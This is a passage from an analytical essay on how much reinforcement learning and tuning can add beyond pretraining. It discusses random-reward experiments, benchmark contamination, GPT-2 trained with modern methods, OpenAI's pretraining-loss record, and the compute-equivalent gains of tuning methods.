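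| MegaMath-Web-Pro, a more carefully refined collection | Large improvement |
| The same, with 10% short worked solutions | No further improvement |
| The same, with 10% short worked solutions and 1% instruction-following examples | Further improvement, after about 200 steps |
| MegaMath-Web-Pro with 10% long chains of thought | Large further improvement, but with sudden drops during training |

The more extra training a base model received, up to 100 billion tokens, the better it performed after reinforcement learning, even where its benchmark scores beforehand had hardly changed. A developer who judges a base model by those scores can therefore misjudge how well it will perform after tuning.

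Wang and colleagues built their final models by training Llama further on 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, then on 20 billion tokens with more worked reasoning. After reinforcement learning, these models performed about as well as Qwen2.5 models of the same size.

The extra training left the model's size unchanged, so capacity had not been limiting Llama. But it used 220 billion tokens, far more than fine-tuning normally does, so it is hard to count the result as a success for fine-tuning. The result fits the controlled experiments, in which the content of pretraining determined how much reinforcement learning could achieve. Some of the new skill may also have come from a bigger model, because the researchers had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct rewrite much of the web text.

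### Random rewards

Qwen models can also improve when the reward is meaningless. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, according to a review, *Checking the Checkers* (2026). Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test.

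*Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect of random rewards to the clipping rule. Random rewards are as likely to give an answer a positive advantage as a negative one, so without clipping the updates should cancel out on average. Clipping limits how much a token's probability can rise in one update. If the limit is a fifth of its current probability, an unlikely token has little room to rise, but a token at 85% can never reach the limit, because a fifth more than 85% is over 100%. Clipping therefore blocks some increases for unlikely tokens and none for very likely ones, so the model drifts toward what it already tends to do. This drift helps Qwen2.5-Math, which tends to reason in the style of computer code, because that style is useful for mathematics, but it doesn't help models with less useful habits.

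Other researchers blame contamination, meaning that test problems were in the pretraining data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) adds that Qwen2.5-Math's developers acknowledged that contamination was possible because the training and validation problems in the MATH dataset are so similar.

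Contamination probably doesn't fully explain the gains from random rewards either. *Checking the Checkers* cites work in which some models outside the Qwen family also gained from random rewards, and the bias from clipping was too small to act as a training signal. *Exploration vs Exploitation* describes clipped updates under random rewards as mainly changing the model's entropy. The studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models, so the review leaves the question open.

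*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports a later experiment that trained an OLMo-2 model on "problems" made of randomly chosen tokens, with rewards decided by coin tosses. The outcome differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the random tokens. The starting model also mattered, since one version of the model changed more than another when both trained on identical answers with identical random rewards. The paper's explanation is that a prompt can draw out useful behaviour by itself, which some of the random updates then happen to reinforce.

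Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the 21.4-point gain must have come from something the model already had, whether that was a habit, a format or a memorised problem. This is strong evidence of sharpening for one model on one benchmark, and a reason to discount other results from the same model family and benchmark. The large gain from training on a single geometry problem, for example, came from the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math, largely on MATH-500. The clean benchmark is a better test of how much correct rewards can teach, and there the correctness of the reward did make a difference.

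### GPT-2 with modern training

If the base model sets the limit, an old base model should respond poorly to new tuning methods. Hugh Zhang tested this in June 2026 in *What If We Knew About RL on Chain-of-Thought in the GPT-2 Era?*, using the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 that OpenAI released in 2019. After reinforcement learning on written reasoning, GPT-2 solved 24% of the grade-school mathematics problems in GSM8K, close to the score of a fine-tuned GPT-3 with 12 billion parameters, eight times as many.

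So better tuning made up for a large difference in pretraining. But the experiment does not quite show what researchers could have done in 2019, because the first examples of written reasoning came from a newer model. As with Gandhi and colleagues' priming, a stronger model supplied a way of reasoning that reinforcement learning could improve.

The 24% is also low by current standards, and GPT-2's size can't be the reason. Hassid and colleagues trained a network of about the same size, without pretraining, on millions of supervised examples, and it did far better on harder problems. GPT-2's pretraining left it too weak for reinforcement learning to raise its score further, but a model of that size could have scored much higher with enough worked solutions to train on.

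### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. He argues in the accompanying essay, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), that the other methods used to build AI systems are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from pretraining. Raschka (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, writing that pretraining gives a model knowledge and post-training lets the model access it.

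The record covers 13 models, all tested on the same held-out text from OpenAI's own code. Yang Liang (2026), reporting for the Chinese site DoNews, gives the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. This means that GPT-3.5 typically gave the right next token a probability of about 37%, and GPT-4 about 40%. Pachocki associates solving long-open mathematical problems with a loss of 0.76, which corresponds to a probability of 47%.

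METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted one straight line to pretraining loss up to February 2026 and another to the loss after that. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year in the first period and about 0.156 a year in the second, 7.1 times as fast (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). An improvement as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would take more than three and a half years at the earlier rate and about six months at the later one.

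Even the slow rate overstates progress in the middle of the period, because GPT-4 came out only months after GPT-3.5. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later.

The flat stretch is open to doubt. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the record corrects for this. If a new tokenizer cuts the same text into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the whole text equally well has a loss per token about 5% higher, so 0.91 becomes 0.96. That change would hide two years of progress at the slow rate. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the held-out dataset is small.

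The steep stretch also has more than one possible explanation. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and released the accumulated improvements together. If so, the rate of 0.156 a year partly reflects catching up and may not last. Less than a year of releases is too little to tell whether this explanation is right.

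Better pretraining algorithms can also lower the loss without a much larger training run. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, far fewer than outsiders had estimated. Better algorithms evidently accounted for much of the reduction in loss.

### What improved while the loss stood still

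The flat years are useful for judging the ceiling, because the products improved a great deal while the loss hardly moved. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, used them to answer Pachocki. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Faisal gives these figures:

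| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic's own scale | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same as 3.5 | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same as 3.5 | 140 |

OpenAI's o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. The score rose 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, with almost no change in loss. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5, which had better pretraining but no comparable training in reasoning, scored only 10 points above GPT-4o. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one.

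That is a fair reading of these releases, and it counts against anyone who expected tuning to be nearly exhausted by 2024. It does not refute Pachocki, because if GPT-4's base model had a lot of unused ability, harnessing it could take years and bring large gains. According to Yang Liang's report, Pachocki said GPT-4's level of loss made efficient chain-of-thought reasoning possible and so led to the o-series. Zhang's result with GPT-2 suggests there is no sharp threshold, since a much weaker base model also learned to reason to some extent once it had examples to start from.

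Equal losses also don't establish that models share a base. Developers of open models usually document which base they used. DeepSeek made R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, by applying reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, and Tülu 3 405B is a tuned version of Llama 3.1 405B. People outside OpenAI commonly assume that o1 and o3 were built on GPT-4o's base model. The models' losses, between 0.902 and 0.904, are compatible with that, but also with further pretraining of the same base or with separate models of similar quality. Accounts of which pretraining run was used for each GPT-5 release rely on press leaks and guesses.

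The wider pattern of releases suggests that reasoning training has a large effect. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that, on three of four measures, reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, looks at each company separately and reports that progress on the index roughly doubled in speed for OpenAI in 2024 and for Anthropic in late 2025. In nostalgebraist's view, each company may have sped up once, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning.

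A one-off jump in performance could suggest a ceiling, because developers may have drawn on unused ability in the base model, which they can do only once per model. A lasting increase in the rate of improvement would mean that reinforcement learning keeps producing gains as developers spend more on it. Releases so far show both, but spending also rose very rapidly while improvement was faster.

### Short answers and long reasoning

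Pretraining and tuning may improve somewhat different abilities. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that a base model's loss is strongly correlated with what its tuned version can do without writing out its reasoning. A model that must answer immediately is limited to what it can compute in a few steps, and better pretraining seems to improve that reliably. A model that writes out its reasoning can split a problem into many such steps, and reinforcement learning teaches it to do so productively.

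That could also help explain why the capability indices did not accelerate in the same way when OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster in 2026. As the Swedish news site Techkoll (2026) reports, METR researchers have suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. An index score would then depend on both a model's loss and its use of those tokens, which can improve at different times. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that had less review than its usual reports.

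In a 2025 essay, Ord tried to divide the gains of reasoning models in a similar way. Reinforcement learning can improve a model's answers at a given length, and it can also enable the model to benefit from much longer answers. Ord attributed most of the improvement to longer reasoning. The distinction affects costs because a developer pays for training once but for long answers every time someone uses the model.

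However, some of what Ord attributes to longer reasoning is also a result of training. Llama did no better at Countdown when its priming examples contained placeholder tokens in place of reasoning, so extra length did not help until the model had learned to use it.

### How much pretraining a tuning method is worth

Before reasoning models appeared, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, proposed a common unit for such comparisons. The compute-equivalent gain of a method is the factor G by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the method:

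score with the method at compute C = score without it at compute G · C

Most of the surveyed methods had a gain of more than 5, and some had a gain of more than 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The survey also covered prompting, tools and ways of choosing among several answers, so its figures are not estimates for fine-tuning alone. They also predate nearly all large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning.

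G depends heavily on the benchmark. If a method adds 5 points, G is 10 when ten times as much pretraining compute also adds 5 points, but only about 3.2 when that much compute adds 10. If no amount of pretraining alone would produce the skill, G has no finite value. GPT-2's failure to write out its reasoning unprompted may be an example. A large G can therefore reflect a weakness of plain pretraining as much as the strength of a method.

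A large gain also doesn't make tuning a substitute for scaling. If a method gives a 20-fold gain at every model size, a developer who keeps the old base model gets that gain once, while a competitor who pretrains a better model gets the same gain from a better starting point. The first developer could keep up only if new tuning methods kept appearing or existing ones kept improving with more compute.

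The second possibility has become expensive. The reinforcement learning for R1 used only about 5% as many GPU hours as its pretraining, whereas Lambert wrote in December 2026 that reinforcement learning now uses more compute than pretraining. The share matters because it determines the price of the next increase:

| Share of total compute used by reinforcement learning | Total cost after ten times as much reinforcement learning |
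|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times the original |
| 5% | 1.45 times |
| 50% | 5.5 times |

When reinforcement learning took up a small share of the training budget, developers could increase spending on it tenfold with little effect on the total cost. They can't do that once it takes up half the budget. If each tenfold increase brings a similar improvement, as in a log-linear law, progress from reinforcement learning should slow to the rate at which total budgets grow, even if the performance curve never flattens. Outsiders could easily mistake this slowdown for a ceiling in the base model.

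### Changes that arrive together

A new release usually has a different base model, new tuning data, more reinforcement learning and longer answers, all at once. Even perfect measurements of the old and new products would not show how much each change contributed, because the changes can strengthen one another. These invented scores show the difficulty:

| | Old tuning | New tuning |
|---|---|---|
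| Old base model | 20 | 50 |
| New base model | 30 | 80 |

The public sees the score rise from 20 to 80. Better tuning adds 30 points on the old base model and 50 on the new one, while the better base model adds 10 points with the old tuning and 30 with the new. Tuning therefore accounts for most of the gain, and it also adds far more on a better base model. The chess experiments showed this kind of interaction, with better-pretrained models gaining more from the same reinforcement learning.

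Tuned models also influence the next base model. Developers use them to write and clean pretraining text, as Wang and colleagues did for Llama, and to help with research on new training methods. Part of a later fall in pretraining loss may therefore come from earlier tuning, although all of it is recorded as a gain from pretraining.

A developer could separate the effects of the base model and the tuning by applying its current tuning to a base model from 2023, and its 2023 tuning to a current base model. To look for a ceiling, it would also have to keep training the older model until the scores stopped rising, then try new problems and a different recipe. Neither OpenAI's loss record nor Kaplan's comparison includes such a test. Zhang's GPT-2 run is the closest to a test of new tuning on an old base model, though it was done at a very small scale and with some help from a newer model.
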